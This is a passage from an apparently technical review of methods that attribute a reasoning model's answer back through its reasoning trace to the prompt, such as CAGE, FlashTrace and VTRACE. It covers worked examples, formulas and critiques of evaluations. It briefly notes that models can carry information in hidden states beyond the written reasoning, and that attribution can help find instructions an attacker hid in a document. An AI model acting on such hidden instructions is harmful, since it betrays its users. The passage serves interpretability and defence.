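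Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model used what it had stored there by copying the stored vectors for 100 dots from one question's run into another's. The visible text stayed the same. The answer to the question that supplied the vectors moved from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, and became its output 13% of the time. This influence would be part of the direct effect in an experiment that fixed only the words, but not in one that fixed the vectors.

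Ordinary reasoning text can carry hidden information too. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a short summary after each block of reasoning, then continue without the block. The model computes the summary's vectors while it still has access to the block. When the researchers recomputed those vectors without the block, leaving the summary's wording unchanged, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell by 15 percentage points. Part of the drop might be because the models weren't trained to run this way. But the researchers also used the vectors to recover information about the block that was missing from the summary's text. This information came from earlier reasoning, but the prompt can influence later vectors by the same mechanism.

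Some experiments alter the vectors directly. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) changes hidden states at the positions of the reasoning tokens and compares the loss of performance with the loss from matched changes elsewhere. This measures how much the model depends on those positions, regardless of the words there. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that better performance with a reasoning trace does not show whether the words, the extra computation or the hidden states are responsible. One test it sets out gives the model the same amount of extra computation without the meaningful text. Without such a test, attribution mass on the trace shows at most that the answer depends on those positions, which is not enough to credit the written reasoning.

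### Which effect matters to the user

Researchers had a similar dispute about simpler models. In an example that Wang and colleagues adapted from Pearl, a model predicts whether a pavement is slippery from the season, the rain, a sprinkler and whether the pavement is wet. The model directly uses only the sprinkler and the wetness. Methods that treat the inputs as independent give the season no credit, although changing the season would change the sprinkler and the wetness, and therefore the prediction. Other methods give the season all the credit and the sprinkler none.

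Wang and colleagues trace the disagreement to where each method draws the boundary of what it explains. For a reasoning model, the comparable choice is whether the trace falls inside that boundary. A trace outside it is an input and absorbs most of the credit, while a trace inside it is part of the computation, so only the prompt can receive credit. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argued that the right choice depends on the application, and found that different choices worked better for credit risk and for biological discovery.

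The season affects the sprinkler in the outside world, so people who preferred direct effects could argue that they were explaining only the model. But with a reasoning model, the model itself generates the trace from the prompt, so someone who wants to explain how it got from a question to an answer has much less reason to leave out the prompt's effect on the trace.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that papers name the kind of Shapley value they compute, because earlier researchers had found four kinds in use under the same name. Papers that report prompt scores for reasoning models should similarly state whether the trace was fixed or regenerated and, if fixed, whether its words or its hidden states were fixed.

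Absorption is a defect for someone looking for sources. A reader may want to find the passage that supplied a figure, or an instruction that an attacker hid in a document, and either may have had its effect early in the reasoning. In an image example from Yuan and colleagues, an officer's cap was important evidence but influenced the answer through words in the trace such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th out of 176 pieces of the image, so a person checking the top of the list would miss it.

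Someone checking the last step needs attribution that credits the reasoning trace. In the algebra problem where the model wrote "C is 0" in its trace, a high score for those words shows the user where the error is. If only the prompt were credited, the user would look for the error in a problem statement that had nothing wrong with it.

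## How can credit be traced through the reasoning back to the prompt?

To find the sources of an answer, a researcher can change the prompt, have the model reason again, and compare the answers over many samples. Recursive attribution is meant to give a similar result from a single recorded transcript. It attributes the answer to all the text before it, attributes the reasoning trace to the text before the trace, and passes the trace's share of the credit back to that earlier text. The two main algorithms for reasoning models are CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), which Walker and Ewetz published in December 2025, and FlashTrace, which Pan and colleagues published in 2026. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies the same idea to the turns of a conversation.

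The arithmetic comes from attention rollout, which *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced to follow information through a model's layers. Rollout treats each attention weight as the proportion of information that passes between two positions. It multiplies the weights along each route to get the amount that travels by that route, then adds up the routes to get the total. In a small model trained to predict whether a verb is singular or plural, rollout raised the rank correlation between final-layer attention and the effect of blanking out each word from 0.29 to 0.71. In a sentiment classifier, the correlation between attention and gradients rose only from 0.09 to 0.13. CAGE and FlashTrace apply the same arithmetic to steps of text instead of layers.

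### An example with two facts

Suppose a user writes "X1 = 4821" (*p*₁) and "X2 = X1 + 100" (*p*₂) in a prompt and asks for X2. The model writes "X1 is 4821" (*t*₁), then "X2 is X1 plus 100, which is 4921" (*t*₂), and answers 4921. Each row of the table below shows, with invented numbers, how the credit for one piece of generated text is divided among the earlier pieces.

| | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *t*₁ | *t*₂ |
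|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t*₁ | 0.9 | 0.1 | | |
| *t*₂ | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Answer | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Flat attribution uses only the last row, where the trace gets 90% of the credit. If the researcher drops the trace and renormalises, *p*₁ gets 0.02/0.10, or 20%, and *p*₂ gets 80%. "X1 = 4821" then looks like a minor source, because most of its influence reaches the answer through *t*₁ and then *t*₂.

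### CAGE adds up every path

CAGE can use any base method that scores the text before a given token. Walker and Ewetz tried five, including sentence removal and integrated gradients. Earlier ways of attributing a response to its prompt apply the base method to each token of the chosen output, discard the scores on generated text and add up the rest. CAGE keeps those scores and also applies the base method to every piece of the trace, which produces a table *T* with a row for each generated piece. It then sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its total, as in the earlier formula for attribution mass. In the resulting matrix *A*, *A*ᵢⱼ is the share of piece *i*'s credit that goes to the earlier piece *j*, as in the table above. The rows for the prompt contain only zeros because the model did not write the prompt.

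The path from the answer to *p*₁ through *t*₁ has a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Multiplying the matrix *A* by itself gives the total weight of all the two-step paths between any two pieces, *A*³ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. The sum over all paths is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The series comes to an end because text can depend only on earlier text, so no path has more steps than there are generated pieces. For the answer in the example,

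$$\begin{aligned}
p_1 &: 0.02 + 0.1\times0.9 + 0.8\times0.4\times0.9 = 0.398\\
p_2 &: 0.08 + 0.1\times0.1 + 0.8\times0.6 + 0.8\times0.4\times0.1 = 0.602
\end{aligned}$$

The share of *p*₁ has almost doubled, from 20% to 39.8%. Most of it, 0.288, came by the longest path.

The two shares add up to 1 because they are the probabilities of where a random walk ends. The walk starts at the answer and steps back through the text, choosing each earlier piece with a probability equal to its weight. It can't stop in the trace, because every row there sums to 1, so it must end in the prompt. It ends at *p*₁ 39.8% of the time. The answer's row of *Y* also contains 0.42 for *t*₁ and 0.8 for *t*₂, the probabilities that the walk passes through them. Those walks also end in the prompt, so adding these numbers to the prompt's shares would count the same walks more than once.

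This result can be computed without inverting a matrix. The prompt's shares are worked out for *t*₁, then for *t*₂, then for the answer, in that order, because each step uses the finished shares of the earlier ones. Walker and Ewetz also give a formula that adds each earlier row once, multiplied by its weight. Applied to the original rows instead of the finished ones, that formula would give 0.11 and 0.57 and leave out the paths through both steps.

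In one of their examples, a prompt lists five facts and asks for three, and the model lists facts 2, 3 and 5. When they attributed only the last two items, flat attribution credited facts 3 and 5, while CAGE also credited fact 2 through the extra paths. They interpret this as the model keeping track of what it has already listed so that it doesn't repeat itself. That is plausible, but they did not test it by removing fact 2 and regenerating the list.

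### FlashTrace scores a whole span at once

CAGE attributes every piece of the trace separately, which is slow when the trace is split into thousands of tokens. FlashTrace treats the whole trace as one target. Its proximity measure, described earlier for information flow routes, comes from *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022).

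A previous measure credited each contribution to a sum by its length alone. Ferrando and colleagues also wanted to count direction, since a long vector that points away from the sum doesn't help produce it. They added up the absolute differences between each contribution and the sum, rather than the squared differences, because a few coordinates in these models have very large values that would dominate if squared.

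For a span *S*, FlashTrace gives each token's vector *y*ᵢ a weight *w*ᵢ, adds up the weighted vectors and compares each source's total contribution with the result:

$$Y_S = \sum_{i\in S} w_i\, y_i \qquad\qquad Z_{j\to S} = \sum_{i\in S} w_i\,\alpha_{ij}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i\in S} w_i\,\alpha_{ij}$$

The second formula removes the loop over target tokens. An attention head computes one value vector *v*ⱼ for each source token *j* (taken here after the head's output projection). It multiplies this vector by the attention weight *α*ᵢⱼ and adds the result to each later position *i*. Because *v*ⱼ is the same for every target, it can come outside the sum. If three target tokens, each with a weight of 1, attend to a source with attention weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, FlashTrace adds the attention weights to get 0.7 and multiplies the vector once. This saves a lot of computation when each vector has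 4,096 numbers and there are thousands of targets.

FlashTrace does this in every layer. It also scores the residual connection, which carries each position's vector past the attention heads, and the feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. It then normalises the scores and adds them up over heads and layers, so the shares from each pass total 1.

FlashTrace adds up contributions across layers, whereas Ferrando and colleagues multiplied the contributions of successive layers to find where information first came from. If a token's vector picked up information from an earlier token in a lower layer, FlashTrace can credit the token that carried the information instead of the one that supplied it.

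The first pass has the answer as its target, with every answer token weighted 1. The second pass has the trace as its target, and each trace token's weight is the share it received in the first pass. Important reasoning tokens therefore count for more. Pan and colleagues call each pass after the first a recursive hop. If *ρ*ₖ is the share that pass *k* gives to the trace, the final score after *K* hops is

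$$w_{\text{final}} = w^{(0)}_{\text{prompt}} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)}_{\text{prompt}} + \rho_0\rho_1\, w^{(2)}_{\text{prompt}} + \dots + \rho_0\cdots\rho_{K-1}\, w^{(K)}_{\text{prompt}}$$

Each hop can only divide the credit that earlier passes left in the trace, and the products of *ρ* scale it accordingly.

In the two-fact example, the first pass gives the last row of the table, so *ρ*₀ is 0.9. The first hop has *t*₁ and *t*₂ as its target, with weights of 0.1 and 0.8. Assume, as an idealisation, that scoring a weighted span gives the weighted average of its rows. The hop then gives

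$$\begin{aligned}
p_1 &: (0.1\times0.9)/0.9 = 0.10\\
p_2 &: (0.1\times0.1 + 0.8\times0.6)/0.9 \approx 0.544\\
t_1 &: (0.8\times0.4)/0.9 \approx 0.356
\end{aligned}$$

Multiplying by *ρ*₀ turns these into 0.09, 0.49 and 0.32. Adding the prompt's shares from the first pass brings *p*₁ to 0.11 and *p*₂ to 0.57, and leaves 0.32 on *t*₁. A second hop splits that 0.32 between the two facts, 90 to 10, and gives the same result as CAGE.

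| Calculation | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | Left in the trace | *p*₁ after renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat attribution | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 20% |
| One hop | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 16% |
| Two hops, or all paths | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0 | 39.8% |

### How many hops are enough?

In the example, tracing back one hop gives a less accurate share for *p*₁ than tracing back none. The share falls from 20% to 16%, while the full calculation gives 39.8%. The hop follows *t*₂ back to *p*₂, which is one step away, but stops at *t*₁ before reaching *p*₁. Stopping early therefore favours facts that enter the reasoning late over facts that the first steps depend on.

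With slightly different numbers, tracing only one hop can also rank the facts in the wrong order. If *t*₂ drew 0.4 from *p*₂ and 0.6 from *t*₁, the full calculation would give *p*₁ 54% and rank it first, while one hop would give it 21% and rank it second.

The share left in the trace after *k* hops is *ρ*₀*ρ*₁…*ρ*ₖ. FlashTrace already computes these factors, so it could report the remainder with almost no extra computation. Readers could then see when the result is incomplete, which the renormalised shares don't show. If every pass left 90% of its credit in the trace, 81% would remain after one hop, and it would take 28 hops to bring the remainder below 5%.

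Pan and colleagues use one hop in all their main experiments. They write that one step often resolves the dependencies in a reasoning chain, and they suggest that later hops add noise. In their tests on MoreHopQA, removal scores barely changed between zero and three hops. But these scores depend heavily on how the inputs are ranked, and in the two-fact example *p*₂ ranks first after zero, one or two hops, even though the share of *p*₁ changes by a factor of more than two. The first hop on MoreHopQA did move attribution from the trace to the prompt, but the removal scores did not reflect this change. One hop may be enough to rank the inputs on these questions, but these tests do not show that it measures how much each input contributed. Liang and colleagues used three hops when they tested how much of the relevant evidence FlashTrace could find.

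Yuan and colleagues object to stopping after a few hops for a similar reason. Their method, VTRACE, adds up all the paths through a model's reasoning about images, with a discount for length:

$$R = \gamma\widehat W + \gamma^2\widehat W^2 + \gamma^3\widehat W^3 + \dots = (I-\gamma\widehat W)^{-1} - I$$

The entries of *Ŵ* are direct scores divided by the largest score in the table, and *γ* sets the discount. If each further step in the two-fact example counted half as much as the one before, *p*₁ would get 29%, between the flat result and the undiscounted one. A discount limits the errors that build up over long paths but brings back some of the bias against early facts.

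In the picture of the officer, following only the strongest path raised the cap from 164th place to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised it to 2nd. In this one example, following a single path lost breadth, because the evidence was spread across many weak paths. FlashTrace keeps that breadth because each hop covers the whole trace at once, but it loses depth when it uses few hops.

### What the assumptions cost

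**CAGE discards negative influence.** Suppose the prompt in the example also said "In the old version, X2 was 1177", and this made 4921 a little less likely. CAGE would give that sentence a score of zero, the same as filler. FlashTrace's proximity measure also gives zero to a contribution that points away from the target. CAGE can miss helpful text too. An instruction to ignore old values might make the model less likely to write a misleading line, which might itself make the right answer less likely. CAGE would give the instruction no credit for this help because it deletes both of these negative links.

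Walker and Ewetz accept this loss because signed scores can change sign at every step or cancel out over long paths. Without normalisation, they can also grow very large; for example, ten steps with a weight of 1.5 each multiply to about 58. To test the two constraints, they ran CAGE on 100 MoreHopQA questions with Qwen3 8B and measured how probable the response remained after they removed high-scoring sentences (lower is better). With sentence removal as the base method, CAGE scored 0.186 with both constraints, 0.212 without normalisation and 0.214 without either. With attention multiplied by integrated gradients, the scores were 0.351, 0.346 and 0.354, so normalising made almost no difference and, if anything, did slight harm. The case for the constraints therefore depends on the base method.

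In DeltaTrace, Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by attributing the whole response in one backward pass. They never multiply one sentence's scores by another's, so they can keep the signs. A passage's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, including both support and opposition. But as the previous section explained, that sum covers everything in the trace, whether or not the answer depends on it.

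Both algorithms require each piece of generated text to divide all of its credit among earlier pieces, even though some of what a model writes comes from its training. In the example about religious minorities, the reply gave three benefits that the question did not mention, but CAGE would still trace 100% of the credit for them to the prompt. Normalising also hides how strong the influence was, because raw scores of 0.001 and 0.003 become 25% and 75%, just as 1 and 3 do. Adding a column for the model's own knowledge, which neither algorithm has, would help.

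FlashTrace can also lose credit because its first pass may give some to earlier words of the answer. These words belong to neither the prompt nor the trace, and the published algorithm doesn't count their share or trace it further. CAGE treats earlier parts of the answer like any other generated text and traces their credit back.

There is more than one way to conserve credit. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, wanted to find the reasoning tokens that matter most, so that reinforcement learning could reward them more. Their method, FlowTracer, follows attention forwards from the question. Attention weights sum to 1 over the sources of each token, but the weights leaving a source can sum to anything, and many lead to text that never affects the answer. FlowTracer first computes how much of each token's influence reaches the answer:

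$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h(k) \qquad\qquad W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

*W*ᵢₖ is the average attention from token *k* to the earlier token *i*, and *h* is 1 at the end point, just after the answer. The new weights *W*′ leaving each token sum to 1, and dead ends receive nothing. With the weights of the two-fact example, *h* is 0.398 for *p*₁ and 0.602 for *p*₂, as in CAGE. But FlowTracer starts the same amount of flow at every prompt token, so each fact would begin with 0.5. Equal starting flow is reasonable for ranking reasoning steps, but the flow no longer shows which fact contributed more. Researchers choose what to conserve based on their purpose.

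Dong and colleagues also tested whether tokens with more flow had more effect on the answer. On grade-school mathematics problems, they blocked attention to 20% of the tokens and had the model continue. The answer changed in 46% of cases when they blocked the tokens with the most flow, 30% for random tokens and 15% for those with the least. This supports using path sums to find important reasoning steps, though the test did not compare parts of the prompt.

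**Linear propagation.** In a linear system, an input's total effect is found by multiplying the direct effects along each path and adding the results. A language model is not linear, and Walker and Ewetz present CAGE as an abstraction, not as a description of the model's internal computation. The most serious problem is that the calculation does not track why a piece of text received credit. Suppose the prompt also contained the earlier instruction to reason in French, and this accounted for 30% of the score of *t*₂. CAGE would pass at least 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 of the answer's credit to the instruction, although the answer depended only on the number in *t*₂.

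FlashTrace is not linear even over a span, because it adds up the target vectors before it measures proximity. Suppose one target token has the vector (3, 1), made of (3, 0) from source *j* and (0, 1) from source *m*. Another has the vector (−3, 1), made of (−3, 0) from source *k* and (0, 1) from *m*. Scoring the targets separately and averaging the results gives *j* and *k* 37.5% each and *m* 25%. Adding the targets first gives (0, 2). Both *j* and *k* have zero proximity to that sum, so *m* receives 100%. Pan and colleagues say such cancellation is possible but that they did not see it harm their results.

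**Sentences or tokens.** Walker and Ewetz report scores between sentences. Three of their five base methods alter whole sentences. For the other two, which use integrated gradients, they score pairs of tokens and average over all pairs that connect two sentences. If only one token in a 20-token sentence matters, with a score of 1, the sentence gets 0.05, while a four-token sentence with one such token gets 0.25. A sentence can also contain several pieces of information. If the model writes "X1 is 4821 and Y1 is 1177" and later uses only X1, CAGE traces credit back to both values. Smaller units reduce this problem. In the French example, tokens for digits and tokens for French words would have separate sources.

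FlashTrace normally works with tokens, but it scores the trace as a single weighted total, which loses some token-level detail. Pan and colleagues report that it works best when the evidence is clear and in one place, such as a named person in a document. When many tokens each contribute a little, the scores spread thinly and important evidence can drop out of the top ranks. Formatting and connecting words can also receive more credit than their meaning justifies. In such cases, Pan and colleagues advise treating the result as a rough indication of where to look.

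### Computing cost

Flat attribution of a short answer takes little compute because there are only a few target tokens. Tracing credit further back also requires scores for the trace, which may be thousands of tokens long. With integrated gradients as its base method, CAGE uses 20 steps for each target token, so a response of 5,000 tokens would need 100,000 gradient calculations. Adding up the paths afterwards takes about 50 million multiplications for one answer even with 10,000 tokens, far fewer than a single run of the model.

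Removal methods need less computation when the pieces they remove are sentences or paragraphs rather than tokens. Pan and colleagues estimate that using sentences makes these methods 20 to 50 times faster. AttriCoT, the method of Wei and colleagues, reuses each run for every later piece, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of pieces. A researcher could put AttriCoT's scores into CAGE's table.

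For *L* layers, *M* target tokens, *N* tokens in total and vectors of length *D*, the number of operations is roughly

$$\text{one target at a time: } L\,N\,M\,D \qquad\qquad \text{FlashTrace: } L\,N\,(M+D)$$

With 5,000 targets and vectors of length 4,096, the ratio is about 2,250. The measured speedup was smaller. For a target of 5,000 tokens after a prompt of 100, one pass of FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds, while information flow routes, the fastest of the older methods, took over 38 minutes. The formula counts only vector arithmetic, which probably explains most of the difference.

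FlashTrace is fast but uses a lot of memory, because it stores the attention weights of every layer, and their number grows with the square of the text's length. With Qwen-3 4B and 2,048 tokens, recomputing each layer's weights when the algorithm reaches it reduced peak memory from 35.4 to 13.4 GiB and increased the time from 2.0 to 2.8 seconds. DeltaTrace, which runs the model twice and makes one backward pass, takes about as long as FlashTrace with one hop. Liang and colleagues measured totals of 11.4 and 12.2 seconds for 16 examples, with somewhat less memory for DeltaTrace.

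For traces of moderate length, the full calculation may be practical. Pan and colleagues also built an exhaustive version that attributes every reasoning token separately at each hop. They say FlashTrace cuts the time from hours to seconds, but on MoreHopQA they measured 11.2 seconds for the exhaustive version and 0.72 seconds for FlashTrace, and the exhaustive version did slightly better on removal tests. With longer traces, a researcher can still add hops to FlashTrace. Each hop takes about as long as the first pass, so at the speed measured for 5,000 tokens, ten hops would take less than four minutes.

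## Do the tracing methods find the right inputs?

CAGE and FlashTrace beat flat attribution in most of their developers' tests, sometimes by a wide margin. The developers used two kinds of test. One checks whether a method credits text already known to be relevant. The other deletes the highest-scoring text and measures how much less likely the model's response becomes. Part of the margin comes from how these tests work, and neither kind has the model redo its reasoning.

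### Known relevant text

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic word problems of at least three sentences. Among the sentences they inserted distractors that read simply "Unrelated sentence." The model solved each problem in its own words, and they attributed the last sentence of its response. They counted every original sentence of the problem as relevant and measured attribution coverage:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[\frac{1}{2n}\le r_j\le\frac{3}{2n}\right]$$

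Here *n* is the number of relevant sentences and *r*ⱼ is the share of the prompt's attribution that sentence *j* receives. A sentence counts as covered if its share is within 50% of an equal split. With three relevant sentences, that means a share between 17% and 50%.

They ran five base methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each with and without CAGE. Adding CAGE raised coverage in 17 of the 20 combinations of method and model. The average gain was 40%, and the largest was 134%, from 0.196 to 0.458. Coverage rose by an average of 87% for two base methods, one that masks a sentence and one that replaces it with text from another language model, compared with 9% for the other three.

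Both of those methods scored low before tracing was added. Even with CAGE, sentence masking reached only 0.42 to 0.44, while integrated gradients without tracing reached 0.55 on the smaller Llama model and 0.58 on the larger Qwen model. On the larger Llama model, integrated gradients scored 0.16, and CAGE did not help. The base method mattered at least as much as the tracing.

The coverage formula also has a weakness, which is that it rewards spreading credit evenly. Suppose a problem has three real sentences with two distractors between them, much like Walker and Ewetz's own example. A method that gave all five sentences 20% each would get full marks, despite not telling the distractors from the real sentences. A method that gave the real sentences 60%, 30% and 10%, and the distractors nothing, would score one third. CAGE adds up many paths, which can even out the scores, so some of its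 gain may come from spreading credit rather than from finding the relevant sentences. The distractors were also easy to ignore, and ones containing an irrelevant number would have made the test harder.

Pan and colleagues again measured recovery, the share of relevant tokens that rank in the top 10% of prompt tokens. On a four-step variable chain, recovery was 75.5% for FlashTrace and 25.3% for information flow routes, the flat method most like FlashTrace. On a ten-step chain, the figures were 51.4% and 15.5%.

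The differences were much smaller when the model only had to look up numbers hidden in unrelated essays, which takes little reasoning and so leaves little to trace. With two numbers to find under two different keys, information flow routes recovered 47.1% and FlashTrace 48.3%. With two numbers under one key, FlashTrace did slightly worse.

With eight keys, every method recovered less than 8%, while a random ranking would recover 10%. If each relevant sentence took up 20 tokens, the eight would total 160 tokens, but the top tenth holds only about 100, so even a perfect method would recover just 64%. The methods fell far short of that, so they must have ranked other text above the relevant sentences, possibly the list of eight keys in the question. Liang and colleagues later reached 13.6% with DeltaTrace, slightly better than chance.

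Pan and colleagues describe the data for these tasks as having context lengths of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, but they say in two other passages that the reported results used 1,024, so the figures above are for short prompts. The longest prompts for which they report any measure of quality have 4,096 tokens.

### The question and the passage

Liang and colleagues repeated the variable-chain test on the examples Pan and colleagues released, but ranked only the tokens of the passage and left out the rest of the prompt, such as the question. The table shows recovery in the top 10% for two versions of the task.

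| | Two steps, three chains: whole prompt | Two steps, three chains: passage only | Four steps, one chain: whole prompt | Four steps, one chain: passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes | 14% | 81% | 25% | 70% |
| AttnLRP | 21% | 83% | 23% | 71% |
| FlashTrace | 70% | 72% | 76% | 68% |

FlashTrace's large lead disappears when only the passage is ranked. The flat methods ranked the parts of the passage well, but they placed the question and other surrounding text above it. So on this task, FlashTrace's main benefit was to shift attribution from the question to the passage. Someone looking for a source in a document can get the same benefit by leaving the question out of the ranking.

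Liang and colleagues ran FlashTrace with three hops and Pan and colleagues ran it with one, so their FlashTrace figures are not strictly comparable. On the number-finding tasks, where both groups ranked the same tokens, the extra hops usually lowered the figures by one or two percentage points. That drop is too small to explain why FlashTrace fell about ten points behind the flat methods with three chains.

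In the pilot study, AttnLRP's recovery fell from 26% to 9% when the model reasoned first. If the question ranked highest there, as it did in the retest, AttnLRP could still have ranked the assignments sensibly below it.

Both groups counted text as relevant if a person would need it, but the model may have used something else. Random numbers reduce this problem. But when a prompt contains only one chain, every variable has the same value, so a model could answer correctly without following any links. The version with three chains rules out that shortcut, and the flat methods did best on it compared with FlashTrace. Pan and colleagues also used HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs. There they counted whole paragraphs as relevant, including sentences that the answer doesn't need, and the model may have learned some of the facts in training.

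### Deletion tests

Deletion tests need no list of relevant text. The researcher removes the prompt's pieces in order of their scores, highest first, and after each step measures how probable the recorded response still is. The two usual summaries are RISE and MAS (magnitude aligned scoring):

$$\text{RISE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k \qquad\qquad \text{MAS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k + |r_k - m_k|\big)$$

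*K* is the number of steps, and *r*ₖ is the probability remaining after step *k*, scaled so that the full prompt gives 1 and an empty prompt gives 0. *m*ₖ is the share of attribution on the remaining text. Lower is better for both.

Suppose a prompt has four sentences and one of them matters far more than the others. If a method ranks that sentence first, the probabilities remaining after each step might be 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0, which gives a RISE of 0.09. If it ranks the sentence last, they might be 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0, which gives a RISE of 0.68. RISE depends only on the order, while MAS also penalises scores of the wrong size. If the first method gave the key sentence 80% of the attribution, 20% would remain after the first step, matching the remaining probability of 0.2. If it gave the sentence only 30%, 70% would remain, and the penalty at that step would be 0.5.

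CAGE beat flat attribution in all 120 of Walker and Ewetz's deletion comparisons, which covered the arithmetic problems, MoreHopQA and a task of listing facts from the prompt. The average improvement was 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on the other two, though some improvements were tiny, such as from 0.185 to 0.184. As with coverage, the gain depends heavily on the base method. In a smaller test with a 14-billion-parameter model, RISE improved from 0.179 to 0.139 with sentence masking, but only from 0.335 to 0.332 with attention multiplied by integrated gradients.

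FlashTrace's results are more mixed. Compared with information flow routes, it lowered RISE from 0.146 to 0.128 on MoreHopQA but only from 0.354 to 0.348 on MATH, a set of competition problems. With a Llama model, the improvement on MATH was larger, from 0.435 to 0.391. On the four-step variable chain, where recovery had tripled, RISE got slightly worse, from 0.102 to 0.110. This is probably also because information flow routes rank the question highly, and removing the question makes a recorded response much less likely. On MAS, FlashTrace did worse than information flow routes on 6 of the 11 retrieval, variable-chain and HotpotQA tasks.

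On HotpotQA, FlashTrace's RISE score fell from 0.036 with 2,048 tokens to 0.025 with 4,096. The score also fell by about a third for information flow routes and by more for AttnLRP, so longer prompts may produce lower scores whatever the method. Pan and colleagues instead take FlashTrace's drop as a sign that it becomes more reliable in longer contexts.

### Did the tracing produce the gains?

Unlike information flow routes, FlashTrace traces credit back through the reasoning, and it adds up the answer's tokens before scoring them instead of averaging their separate scores. Pan and colleagues' results on MoreHopQA help separate the effects of these two differences.

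| Method | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes | 0.146 | 0.228 |
| FlashTrace, no hops | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| FlashTrace, one hop | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| FlashTrace, two hops | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| FlashTrace, three hops | 0.133 | 0.209 |
| Exhaustive tracing | 0.116 | 0.193 |

FlashTrace with no hops is a flat method, and it already achieves the full RISE gain. Adding the first hop made RISE slightly worse and MAS about 2% better, which contradicts Pan and colleagues' claim that attribution without hops "performs poorly" and that one hop improves it significantly. The gain must come mainly from how FlashTrace combines the answer's tokens. Pan and colleagues present tracing as the remedy for absorption in the main text, but in an appendix they cite FlashTrace's higher recovery rates as a reason to add up tokens rather than average them. They report no recovery rate without hops, so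 their figures don't show how much of the rise to 75.5% depended on tracing.

The exhaustive version, which traces token by token with information flow routes, gives better evidence for tracing. It lowered that method's RISE from 0.146 to 0.116, an improvement of about 20%. Pan and colleagues say that FlashTrace matches the exhaustive version, but FlashTrace's RISE is 10% higher. Detailed tracing may therefore help where a single hop over the whole trace does not.

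The deletion test in principle strongly favours tracing, because it scores the probability of the trace and the answer together, while Pan and colleagues' baselines attribute only the answer. If the trace has 500 tokens and the answer has 5, then 99% of the scored tokens are in the trace, which the baselines don't attribute. A hop through the trace attributes the reasoning to the inputs, which is much closer to what the test measures.

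The size of the advantage varies. The mismatch cannot explain FlashTrace's lead on MoreHopQA, because the version with no hops attributes only the answer and does just as well. It could explain some or all of the exhaustive version's gain. The widest gap in the paper, a RISE of 0.013 against 0.710, is on a code-editing task where FlashTrace attributed all of the generated code and the baselines attributed only its last line.

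Liang and colleagues measured a RISE score of 0.232 on MATH for DeltaTrace, whose target is the whole response, and 0.349 for FlashTrace. Much of that difference may come from the match between DeltaTrace's target and the test, though the two methods differ in other ways. DeltaTrace may also benefit from masking text with the same special token that the test uses for deletion. It would be fairer to give every method the same target, or to score only the answer.

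CAGE's tests may have the same problem. Walker and Ewetz say they measured the probability of the original output, which could mean the sentences they were explaining or the whole response.

### What a fixed response leaves out

None of these deletion tests lets the model generate new reasoning after an input is deleted, so none measures the input's total effect on the answer. If a test scores the whole response, a method gets credit for giving a high rank to an instruction like the earlier one to reason in French, which changes the trace but not the answer. A method gets almost no credit for ranking "X1 = 4821" first when only the answer is scored, because the trace repeats the number.

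### Images and text together

The evidence for adding up all paths is stronger in models that take images as well as text. In September 2026, Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE, which adds up all paths, on such models. Image patches have a lot in common with one another, so before scoring, VTRACE subtracts the average contribution of all image tokens from each patch, and does the same for the words of the prompt. After adding up the paths, it adjusts the balance between image and text by masking the image, the text and then both, and using Shapley values to divide the fall in the response's probability between them.

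Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods, including FlashTrace and FlowTracer, on six visual reasoning benchmarks, mainly with Qwen3-VL-8B. They used deletion tests and insertion tests. An insertion test starts from a fully masked input and restores the pieces with the highest attribution scores first, so a higher result is better. When they ranked image and text together, VTRACE improved deletion by 18.0% and insertion by 7.1% over the best of the other methods on each benchmark. When they ranked only the image, the gains were 9.3% and 6.8%. VTRACE also did better than the other methods on responses with wrong answers, which most of the FlashTrace tests excluded.

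The results for a version without indirect paths are more informative. Removing these paths worsened RISE for deletion from 0.187 to 0.273 with image and text together, much more than removing either of the other two steps. Both versions attributed the complete response, so this comparison avoids the mismatch between target and test. The final adjustment does resemble the test, since both mask parts of the input and score the recorded response. But leaving it out raised RISE only to 0.200, and it has no effect on rankings within the image.

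Yuan and colleagues also measured absorption in images. The image received 0.7% of the credit for the answer with direct scores, 1.6% with paths of up to two steps, 6.2% with up to eight, and 8.5% with all paths. A method that stopped after one or two steps would have missed most of the image's share. Rankings based on longer paths also did better in both their deletion and insertion tests, so the extra credit was not just noise.

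These experiments also kept the recorded response fixed, so they show only that tracing indirect paths helps find the inputs that make a given piece of reasoning likely.

### Comparison with fresh reasoning

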